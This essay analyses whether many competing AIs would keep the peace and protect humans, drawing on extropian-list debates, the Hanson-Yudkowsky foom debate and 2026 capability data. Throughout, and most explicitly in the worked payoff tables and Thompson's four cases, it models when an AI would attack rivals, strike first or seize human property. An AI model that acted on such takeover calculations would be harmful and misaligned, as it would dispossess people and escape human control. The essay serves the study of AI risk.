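Moravec imagined that machines beyond Earth would live in peace with one another without any such laws. When a company failed, its research division might be left unsupervised in space, and would start to redesign itself. Many such machines would compete there, along with former humans. He expected them to settle most conflicts through compromises, joint ventures or mergers. Reputation would help, since a known cheat would struggle to find partners. A superintelligence could keep track of billions of others, while a human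 can maintain roughly two hundred personal relationships.

Moravec told Platt that another reason these machines would rarely go to war is that fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". Two machines of similar power would hold back even without police, because even the winner would be left weak enough for another machine to consume.

But that reason applies only when the victim can fight back. A machine that takes something from humans may hardly weaken itself, so the third entity has no new weakness to exploit. Moravec did not expect the peace in space to extend to people. He told Platt that the machines would eventually be tempted to use the Earth for their own purposes and that humanity would not last long then, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless".

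### Trade that creates its own rivals

In 1999 the extropians were still arguing about whether a superintelligence would want equals. In a discussion that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 August, More argued that even superpowerful beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange. A subscriber called den Otter replied that a mind able to expand itself at will would never need peers, because it could make more computing modules whenever it ran into an obstacle. Yudkowsky agreed with den Otter.

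Sandberg's message of 17 August gives a reason to side with More. Sandberg imagines a rising machine that hires others and might pay a contractor with an old "cognitive core". The contractor would then have the leading machine's previous thinking equipment and might be only one generation behind. If this happened often, trade would produce "competitors/partners of close to the same power level", the second of Sandberg's two reasons for expecting peace.

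Hanson's sentence had included no such mechanism, but Sandberg's depends on what the leader is willing to sell. A machine that wanted to stay ahead could keep its old cores and pay in some other way, or follow den Otter's suggestion and do the work with more hardware of its own. Sandberg also did not say what the near-equals would do to a machine that attacked humans.

### Writers who state the premise openly

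Later versions of the argument are often more explicit. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of a book on voluntary cooperation, describes a framework in which every agent faces others that "hold each other in check". According to the chapter, an agent has an interest in upholding this framework if it is a small player among many with different goals.

The chapter traces the idea to 1988, when the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems", much as institutions control other institutions. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought a world where many AIs stop the occasional bad actor was much more likely than one with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

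Like Moravec, the Foresight Institute treats the balance as something to be designed. Its model is the United States Constitution, which set institutions against one another and gave each official only as much power as the job required. The institute says that people today need only preserve "robust multipolarity" until later intelligences can build on it. But such a constitution limits offices that already exist, and it would be much harder to apply to a machine that became more powerful than all of them before anyone noticed.

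Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, makes the argument most clearly. His paper *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs with wages and property would have something to lose from a revolt. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its earnings and buy them. It might prefer to seize the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but revolution is risky. Assadi concludes that the same incentive would restrain this AI too "if there are many AIs and single-handed revolution is impossible".

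That condition is the balance premise. Assadi also says that when only one agent matters, it does not need to keep anyone's trust, and so has no instrumental reason not to steal everything.

Assadi argues that AIs would not need a police force to keep the peace, and uses Alaska as an analogy. Property there, excluding federal property, is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't do this mainly because people everywhere would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that robbed humans would cause the same alarm among themselves.

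Assadi's example of a government that took nearly everything is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Industrial output fell by 80%, Assadi told Filan (2026) in *48*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the seizures cannot explain the whole fall. The example shows that a state can ruin its own economy by abolishing property, but the people who lost their property were the ones whose work kept the economy going.

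Filan made the same point about humans who no longer produce anything, arguing that AIs could draw the line between the useful and the useless. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will one day be obsolete and will want a rule that protects those who have stopped working. This reply depends on AIs expecting better AIs to overtake them, or perhaps wanting to retire.

Assadi writes that secure property doesn't depend on "the balance of hard power", which seems to conflict with the "if". The two are compatible because humans can be weaker than the AIs, as long as no single AI is a match for all the others. Assadi names Hanson's 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values* as a related piece, and Hanson had been making his case for institutions since 1996.

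### The premises, one by one

Put together, these texts contain an argument with five premises:

1. Many AIs exist.
2. None of them far outstrips the rest.
3. They do not act as one.
4. They punish the use of force.
5. The protection covers humans.

If all five assumptions are true, an AI that tries to rob humans will face opponents that can beat it and choose to fight, whatever its goals are. The argument depends on each assumption. A hundred AIs would not protect humans if one were stronger than the other 99 combined, if all of them agreed to attack, or if they punished only theft from one another.

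The writers relied on the premises in different ways. Some argued for a premise, some proposed to make it true by law, and some did not mention it.

| | Hanson, 1996 | Moravec, 1993 | Sandberg, 1999 | Assadi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many AIs exist | Takes it for granted | Antitrust rules split large companies | Expects it, because leaders will hire others | States it as a condition |
| None far outstrips the rest | Expects it, without giving a reason | Antitrust rules, and limits on growth on Earth | Expects steady improvement, with followers close behind | Expects AIs to gain power gradually |
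| They do not act as one | Does not discuss it | Antitrust rules limit collusion | Does not discuss it | Argues that perfect coordination is unlikely |
| They punish force | Expects AIs to "police each other" | Police clauses require it | Leaves it implicit | Relies on fear of being next |
| The protection covers humans | Assumes it | Writes human rights into company law | Points to economic ties with the weak | Argues that robbing humans sets a precedent |

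Hanson and Sandberg don't discuss in their messages whether the AIs might combine. They had reason to overlook this, since both thought of AIs as participants in a market, where firms compete. But firms also form cartels, which is why Moravec put a limit on collusion in the same clause that would break up large companies.

The next section, *Whether AIs should be expected to stay close in power*, examines the premises that there will be many AIs and that none will become far more powerful than the rest. *What is left of the argument if one system dominates* considers what follows if those premises are false. *What happens if AIs form a coalition* examines the premise that the AIs do not act as one. *Whether peace among AIs would cover humans* discusses the remaining two premises together, because AIs that reliably punish force among themselves might still ignore it when the victim is human.

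### An illustration with ten equal AIs

To illustrate how the premises work together, suppose there are ten AIs, each with a power of 1, and humans have no power of their own. Human property is worth 100 to whoever seizes it, while trade with humans is worth 2 to each AI. The attackers' chance of success equals their share of the total power in the fight, and if they fail, they lose 100 in total.

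One AI now considers an attack that the other nine would resist. The attacker has 1 of the 10 units of power in the conflict, so its chance of success is 10%.

| Choice | Outcome | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Success | 10% | +100 | +10 |
| Attack | Failure | 90% | −100 | −90 |
| **Attack, overall** | | | | **−80** |
| **Trade** | | 100% | +2 | **+2** |

Each of the ten AIs expects to lose 80 by attacking and to gain 2 by trading, so each one trades, whether or not it cares about humans.

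Under the seizure condition, if the attempt itself has no separate cost, this AI would attack only if its chance of success were above (2 + 100) / (100 + 100), or 51%. Its chance is 10%, so it would stay peaceful even if it had badly underestimated its own strength. At these odds, an attack would become attractive only if the property were worth more than 920, over nine times its value in the example.

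As in the earlier example with food and computing, the penalty for failure matters far more than trade. Without trade, the threshold for attacking would drop only to 50%. But if a failed attacker lost nothing, the AI would attack even with nine opponents against it, because a 10% chance of taking 100 is worth 10, five times the gain from trade. A loss of about 9 would be enough to deter it.

An effective penalty may be harder to arrange for a program than for a person. An AI with copies of itself on other computers might lose very little if the police destroyed one of them. Hanson's threat against a machine's kin makes more sense in such a case, because punishing the copies too would restore the penalty.

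The example also assumes that all nine of the others fight and lose nothing by fighting. Real defenders would have to spend resources and accept some risk, and each would prefer to let the others do it. At these odds, though, the attacker would still do better by trading even if only one of the nine resisted. Its chance of winning would rise to 50% and its expected gain from attacking would rise to zero, slightly less than the 2 it gets from trade.

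The rule that links power to success is another simplification. In many real conflicts, a larger force wins more often than in proportion to its share of the total power. If the odds depended on the square of each side's power, a lone attacker would have one chance in 82 against nine equals, and the peace would be even safer. But the same rule would also favour an AI that had pulled ahead, since one with nine times the combined power of everyone else would succeed 81 times out of 82.

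## Whether AIs should be expected to stay close in power

Hanson predicted in 1996 that no AI would get far ahead of the others, but he defended this prediction at length only in debates in 1998 and 2008. Since then, AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how far apart real systems are. These measurements are useful, but they mostly don't capture the kind of closeness that the peaceful-trade argument depends on.

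### What comparable power means

The balance premise requires that no single AI could defeat all those that would resist it before they could respond, but the AIs need not be equally powerful.

In the earlier example of ten AIs, suppose one has a power of 3 and the other nine still have 1 each. The strongest AI could easily beat any one rival, but against all nine it would have 3 of the 12 units of power, and so a 25% chance of success. It would expect to lose 50 by attacking and gain 2 by trading, so it would still trade. It would need a power of about 9.4 to reach the 51% chance at which an attack becomes worthwhile.

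Equally capable AIs can also fail to be comparable in this sense. If any one of ten identical AIs could disable the other nine before they noticed, whichever struck first would win, even though all ten would have scored the same on every test beforehand.

An AI can lead others in time, ability or usable force. Its lead in time is how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Its lead in ability is how much better it is than the follower at a given moment, and its lead in usable force is how much it could seize or destroy while others resist.

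The faster AIs improve, the larger the lead in ability that comes from a given lead in time. If ability doubles every year, a 13-week lead makes the leader about 19% better. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it 8,192 times better.

Force also depends on computers, factories, weapons, money and how well rivals have prepared. A company that accounts for a ten-thousandth of the world's output could become a hundred times more productive and still account for only about 1%. But it might be able to dominate if its new skill was breaking into everyone else's computers.

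### The feedback loop and the breakthrough

On 3 September 1996, Bostrom guessed that a lone malicious AI would need decades to annihilate humanity. Dan Clemmensen, another subscriber to the extropians' list, replied the same day that he thought it would take weeks.

Clemmensen argued that an AI can raise its own intelligence by adding computing capacity and by using its existing intelligence to discover other methods. Each gain makes the next one easier to find, so even a moderately inventive AI would soon become far more inventive. He thought this applied to any superintelligence made up largely of computers, as he expected the early ones to be. He also thought that such a system would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it aimed to preserve people.

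Clemmensen's argument was about how fast one AI would grow, and he did not mention rivals. Two AIs with the same feedback loop might grow in power together. The next day, Bostrom wrote that if there are breakthroughs to be made in computer technology, the first AI intelligent enough to find one could use it to become more intelligent, find another, and pull ahead of the rest at an increasing rate. He attributed this view to Clemmensen.

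Bostrom's example was nanotechnology. If it was as powerful as Drexler believed, an AI would need only access to a nanotechnology laboratory to win, and the contest would be over before anyone else "had realised it had begun".

In this scenario, a short lead in time becomes a huge lead in ability, which immediately becomes a lead in force. Either step could fail. The breakthrough might need years of experiments, or the AI might design a weapon in an hour and then need months to build and test it while its rivals watched. Bostrom made the second step look easy by choosing a technology that would let a machine build almost anything quickly.

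Bostrom thought the number of powerful AIs depended on the speed of takeoff. If progress was slower, the first AI would probably not be alone, because its discoveries would spread and others would use them to build more AIs. He doubted that these AIs would protect humans, since they might inherit the first one's values.

### How feedback could widen a small lead

The list debated that speed in September 1998. Hanson thought the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth was an illustration by Yudkowsky, in which researchers as intelligent as humans run on computers and work on making computers faster. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

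Their discussion, which Finney and colleagues preserved, was about the growth of computing as a whole, but the same illustration can show what would happen to a project that starts later. On this schedule, speed after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*) times the starting speed. Suppose a second project starts three months after the first, follows the same schedule and copies nothing from it.

| Time since the leader started | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader's advantage |
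|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.07 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 8 | 2 times |
| 3 years 10½ months | 32 | 10.7 | 3 times |
| 4 days before the end of year 4 | 365 | 15.3 | 24 times |

If speed doubled every two years, a three-month lead would always give a speed advantage of about 9%. With the accelerating schedule, the advantage starts slightly smaller and then grows without limit. The two projects look like close rivals for more than three and a half years, so an observer who measured the gap during that time would have little warning of how large it would become.

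Yudkowsky didn't think this schedule was realistic. He called it an introduction to positive feedback and said it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He expected these to make the real process faster.

Hanson doubted that growth follows the speed of thought so closely. He pointed out that economic growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers had become much faster in the twentieth century without speeding up growth much. He also didn't expect doubling the number of computer researchers to halve the time computers take to double in speed.

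Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to affect growth, and that this could change within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if total computing power became what mattered, present trends would give a doubling perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for the kind of explosion Vinge had described.

Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used chips to design better chips, and he saw no reason why this feedback loop should become explosive when computers started to contribute ideas as well. His example shows that feedback doesn't always produce runaway growth. But in every case that he or Hanson could observe, the loop included humans, whose thinking did not speed up, so the cases could not show what would happen without that limit.

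### Whether improvements stay with one project

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff again in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in capability. This time they soon agreed that the main issue was locality, or whether a single project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

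Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who planned to use better computer tools to build still better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ideas.

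Yudkowsky believed that an AI would differ from Engelbart's team, whose engineers had better tools but the same brains. An AI that passed a certain threshold could redesign its own mind, then use the better mind to redesign itself again. He thought this process could continue far past the human level, because neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and human thinking has many obvious flaws.

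He argued that these gains would stay with one system because AI projects used such different designs that their programs could not easily exchange what they had learned. Two AIs that saw the same apple would form different internal concepts of it, so their further thoughts about it would effectively be in different languages. An AI could also change its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change for a system with different code, so its improvements, and the further improvements they led to, would stay with it.

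Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of an economy of specialised AIs that needed each other. Human abilities draw on many parts of the mind working together, so he thought a machine that could do biology research as well as a person could probably learn many other jobs too. Such a machine would have little need for others' skills, but Sandberg's 1999 suggestion that a rising AI would hire others depends on that need.

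He allowed some exceptions. AIs with the same basic design might share what they had learned, and an important new algorithm might be worth selling. But he thought that AIs advanced enough to use one another's improvements could already do AI research by themselves, so a takeoff would probably have started before such a market existed.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was looking at visionary research projects, which always take incompatible approaches. New technologies, he said, usually begin in many forms and then converge on common standards, after which loners rarely beat groups that share improvements. He distinguished a system's architecture (its few most important design features) from its content (the many small pieces that fill it). If AIs improved mainly by gathering more content, and developers shared much of it, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any single project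 pulling far ahead.

Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how unequal competitors become. A winner gets further ahead if success brings more resources, or if a few crucial design choices decide the result. Competitors stay closer if information leaks, if they share standards, or if they need each other's products, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. He thought the first living things on Earth had eliminated every other form of life, whereas farming and industry had spread more evenly. He attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

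Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors mattered and proposed others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve. Hanson estimated that an unimportant AI would need to become more than 10²⁰ times as capable before it could take over the world. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it only a million times better, which he considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might need to improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million to get from the critical threshold to nanotechnology, and that further growth would follow.

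Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. Hanson measured total capacity to do things, roughly as economic output, and reasoned that something able to take over the world must have about as much capacity as the world. Yudkowsky measured the ability needed to reach one decisive technology. An AI with much less total capacity than the rest of the world could still win if that technology let it strike before the rest of the world could use its capacity.

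Yudkowsky said his case would hold even if takeoff lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. In a 2013 technical paper, which he announced in *New report*, he still listed as an open question whether one project or the whole economy would take off.

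AI has since developed in ways that neither man expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but today's language models get most of their knowledge from huge amounts of ordinary text. They can also do many different jobs, as Yudkowsky predicted. But Yudkowsky doubted that developers could get "cognitive content" off the shelf, and now anyone can download an open-weight model, a trained AI whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. This supports Hanson's view that developers can share gains, though a leader that wants to keep its gains can choose not to publish.

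### The odds of a single winner

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the question as a race in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. They assume that the first AI to complete takeoff would like to disable any rival before the rival can interfere with its plans. The second AI completes takeoff after a lag, *L*, and then needs time *D* to set up a defence. The leader needs time *A* to prepare and carry out an attack. It becomes the only power if

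*A* < *L* + *D*

The follower loses if either its lag behind the leader or the time it needs to defend itself is longer than the time the leader needs to attack.

For example, someone might think the lag will probably be months, while an attack or defence will take days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give one set of probabilities that fits these beliefs, and it implies at least a 92% chance of a single winner. In a second example, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack 6 and a defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. If the lag instead averages 15 and an attack 30, while defence stays at 3, the chance falls to about 0.3%. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

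The length of takeoff doesn't appear in the condition, because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff time. This contradicts Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff would leave several AIs in the contest. But the model assumes that a follower is defenceless until it completes its own takeoff. If takeoff lasted five years, a follower three months behind would probably be almost as capable as the leader when the leader attacked, and could already have built some defences. A slow takeoff may therefore do more to keep several AIs in the contest than the model implies.

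Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be faster than defence, for a reason that comes from computer security. If an attacker and a defender can each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in. If both sides invest much more, the advantage may move to the defender, who can then find and repair nearly every flaw. AIs that are very good at finding flaws could therefore make attacks easier for a while and much harder later.

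The balance premise is more plausible when there are more AIs, because the attacker must satisfy a separate condition for each opponent and divide its resources among them. With an independent 92% chance of beating each of nine opponents, it would have only a 47% chance of beating them all. That is just below the 51% that made an attack worthwhile in the example with ten AIs. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a new method of attack that worked on one opponent would probably work on others.

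An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack, because an unseen leader might strike while it prepares to attack. Secrecy could therefore help keep the peace among AIs, although it would also help a leader hide.

### The leads in 2026

In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At this pace, a model one year ahead of another would have a time horizon about ten times as long.

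A one-year lead used to mean a much smaller gap. According to the forum essay *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, before 2024 time horizons had grown only about threefold a year. The essay predicted that the later pace of tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

In the example with ten AIs, a machine ten times as strong as each of the others would have a 53% chance of beating all nine together, enough to make an attack worthwhile. But ten times the time horizon doesn't necessarily mean ten times the power. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that test scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A small rise in a score could mean a large gain in what the model can do, or the reverse.

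AIs also perform worse in real work than on tests. METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on its new tasks. But OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that tests select for tidy tasks and that the gap between performance on tests and in real work is growing. A one-year lead may therefore amount to less than a factor of ten in practice.

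The feedback that Clemmensen described has started, though people are still part of it. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Staff told METR that most of the research was still AI-assisted and not fully autonomous.

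This is the kind of local gain that Yudkowsky predicted, because a company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has it. If a leader three months ahead advanced at twice its rival's speed for a year, its lead would grow to fifteen months, measured at the rival's pace. If both companies doubled their speed, the leader would still be ahead by the same amount of progress, but the rival would cover it in half the time. OpenAI's agents are also doing more of its research, so the speed-up isn't confined to one company. The two companies' figures measure different things, however, and don't show whose research is speeding up more.

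Results in mathematics and computer science suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are close. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). Anthropic published its own refutation within days, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP and an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

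These near-ties are good evidence that neither company is far ahead of the other in mathematics. But a shared result shows only that both systems were good enough to reach it, and one may have been capable of much more. Publication dates can also mislead. Anthropic's model had found the core of its algorithm by 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. In addition, one company may hurry to publish when it hears that the other has succeeded.

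Direct comparisons of the leading companies' models usually rank them without estimating how far apart they are in time. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and both nearly completed the attack (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026)).

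The gap between closed and open-weight models is easier to measure. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla, which advocates open models, used METR's data to estimate a gap of 4.4 months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

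The gap is wider in hacking, which is more relevant to usable force. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The AI Security Institute found a gap of about four months on short hacking tasks and seven on simulated networks, although it had fewer network tests and gave them less weight. For most of 2025 it had estimated the gap at six to ten months. If METR's growth rate applied to hacking, a seven-month gap would amount to nearly a factor of four.

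A lag of three to seven months could be very long in a conflict, even though it is short for an industry. If a defence took three days to prepare, a follower 93 days behind would be safe only if the leader needed more than 96 days to attack. Even a ten-day lag would be too long if an attack took six days.

### From rival products to rival superintelligences

Public models show how advanced the companies' AI was when they last released something. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's data included three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration of AI R&D is hard to see in the public models alone. Two companies with similar products could therefore have internal models that differ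 widely in capability, and a company with a weaker product could even be ahead.

Information may also leak less in future. Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close, and information does leak today when researchers publish papers, change jobs and study rival products. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could speed up other developers. A superintelligence that controlled its own research could be even more secretive. It would not need to hire staff who might leave, and it could stop selling access to itself once it no longer needed the money.

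Equal ability on a test also doesn't mean equal power to act. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top on the index Mozilla used. If the leader can run a million copies of its model, and someone who downloads a three-month-old model can run only ten, the follower may have almost the leader's ability but hardly any of its power.

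A million copies of one AI would not count as a million separate powers unless they were willing to oppose one another. AI competition in 2026 is mostly between companies, which own the computers, choose what the models work on and answer to courts and customers. This competition shows that several companies can build similar systems at about the same time, but not how the systems would compare if each controlled its own resources, because none of them does yet.

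The evidence still gives some reason to expect AIs to stay close in power. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario could grow from weak and unnoticed to dominant within weeks, whereas the leading systems of 2026 belong to large companies that many people are watching. Anthropic was also able to double its pace while OpenAI matched some of its best results, which suggests that the early stages of feedback don't immediately produce a runaway leader.

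But as progress accelerates, rivals will have to shorten their lag to stay as close in ability as before. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a follower 93 days behind would have to cut its lag to about 46 days. If the doubling time fell to a week, the lag would have to be about six days.

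## What is left of the argument if one system dominates

In the example of ten equal AIs, an attacker had one chance in ten of beating the other nine. Now suppose one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, so that it has a power of 100 while the other nine still have 1 each. Human property is still worth 100 to whoever seizes it, a failed attacker still loses 100, and trade with humans is still worth 2.

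The strong AI has 100 of the 109 units of power, so its chance of success is about 92% even if all nine others fight. It can expect to gain about 83 by attacking, so trade worth 2 no longer deters it.

Only *p* has changed in the seizure condition, *pS* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > *T*, but its increase also cuts the expected penalty for failure, (1 − *p*)*L*, from 90 to about 8.

A harsher penalty would help very little. Trade would become the better choice again only if the loss on failure rose from 100 to about 1,090. If the AI's power were 10,000, the loss would have to be about 109,000, and the nine AIs needed to inflict it would almost certainly be beaten first.

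In a real conflict *S* would probably grow too, since the strong AI could take the nine rivals' property as well as the humans'.

### Why an AI might use its advantage

A power that could seize a great deal doesn't always try. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to take over the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who argued for threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States instead offered to hand its nuclear technology to an international agency. Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

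The United States' decision not to use its nuclear lead against the Soviet Union may be weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The reader doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it, in which case the American lead was never decisive.

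Bostrom's book lists things that might stop a human organisation from using a decisive lead, and argues that each could be weaker or absent in an AI. One is that people usually value extra wealth less the more they already have. A person won't normally stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so an AI that valued every unit of resources equally would accept them if the odds were slightly better. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, applies the same point to the Cold War, when each superpower envied the other's holdings but feared losing its own.

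People also follow rules that don't maximise anything, such as stopping when they have enough or refusing to do certain things whatever the benefit. They are often unsure what would happen if they seized power, since even successful revolutions frequently disappoint their leaders. An AI might have no such rules, and a superintelligence might be much better at predicting the result of seizing power.

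A human group also has to worry that its own members will turn on each other. Suppose sixty people out of a hundred could seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty might then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five might exclude the other fifteen. So each of the original hundred has a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem, though one whose copies could disagree might.

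Bostrom's last factor is *C*, the cost of the attempt. Conquering the world in the 1940s would have killed an enormous number of people. But he imagined a country so advanced that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without injuring anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm. In that case, *C* would be close to zero.

These reasons show that an AI might lack human restraint, but not that it must. Developers can try to build some of it in. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes experiments in training AIs on twelve versions of a written constitution designed to make them cautious about risk, so that people could make deals with them even if the AIs' goals were wrong. The training also strengthened the AIs' preference for immediate rewards. The researchers warn against relying on the training as a safeguard until someone understands this side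 effect.

Even a moderately cautious dominant AI would do better by attacking in the example. Suppose it owns 100 units, would lose them all if its attack failed, and its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources. Attacking would score about 13.0 on this scale, compared with 10.1 for trading. When the ten AIs were equal, attacking would have scored only 1.4.

Bostrom left open whether using a dominant position would be bad for everyone else. He wasn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection if the winner set up a fair and representative world government. But people's fate would then depend on the winner's goals, and the peaceful-trade argument was supposed to hold whatever those goals were.

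### Thompson's four cases

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has made the strongest attempt to show that people could keep some protection without a balance of power. The AI in his model places no value on human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson then removes the humans' means of protection one at a time. He ranks the payoffs without giving them values, so the numbers here are only examples.

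*Humans can punish theft.* The AI chooses between trading and stealing, and people then choose whether to punish theft. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. People will punish only if this costs them less than the theft does. If a theft did 50 units of harm and it cost 20 to recover the stolen zinc and punish the AI, the AI would expect punishment and would trade. If enforcement cost 80, it would steal. Hanson first described a world like this, with police and courts, but they could not restrain an AI that is already dominant.

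*Humans can flee.* No government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their production there. The AI can now "skim", taking little enough that people stay. For example, stealing everything might bring it 100 in the first year and then 10 a year from whoever remains, while skimming might bring 30 every year.

The better choice depends on the AI's patience, which Thompson measures with a discount factor, *δ*. This is the value today of one unit of resources that will arrive a year from now. If *S* is the first year's loot from stealing everything, *R* the reduced takings in each later year, and *M* the moderate amount from skimming, the AI skims when

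*δ*(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *M*

With these numbers, *δ* must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

Flight protects only what people can take with them. If the AI wants their land, mines or sunlight, they will have to leave these behind. Flight also helps only if the neighbouring AIs take less than the first one did, which Thompson assumes.

*Humans are trapped under one AI.* Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft has an "encompassing interest" in what the subjects produce. If the AI takes everything, people stop producing much beyond their own needs, so it may do better to tax them. The condition is the same as for skimming, and with the same numbers the AI taxes people if *δ* is at least 0.78. It might also fix its tax rate or promise not to take property without due process, because people would then invest more, giving it more to tax.

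Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some safety researchers have proposed as a way to stop them seeking power, could backfire. If he is right, a dominant AI trained this way might be more likely to take everything at once.

But patience also depends on what else the AI could do with its resources. If it could double them every year by investing elsewhere, a unit that arrived next year would be worth only half as much as a unit today. Its discount factor would then be 0.5, and it would rob people even if it expected to live forever. Thompson's argument from patience therefore gets weaker as takeoff gets faster.

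*The AI has no lasting stake in humans.* It gets one chance to take from them and gains nothing from what they produce afterwards. People who expect theft will produce only enough to live on, even without an organised strike, because nobody gains by producing a surplus that the AI will steal. The AI can't steal goods that people haven't produced yet, such as zinc, so if it wants more than the little they have, it has to pay in advance for later delivery.

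Suppose a delivery is worth 2 to the AI, ignoring people and doing something else is worth 1.5, and robbing them of their bare subsistence is worth 1. The AI will pay in advance if a delivery later is worth at least three quarters as much to it as one now. Otherwise it will ignore them.

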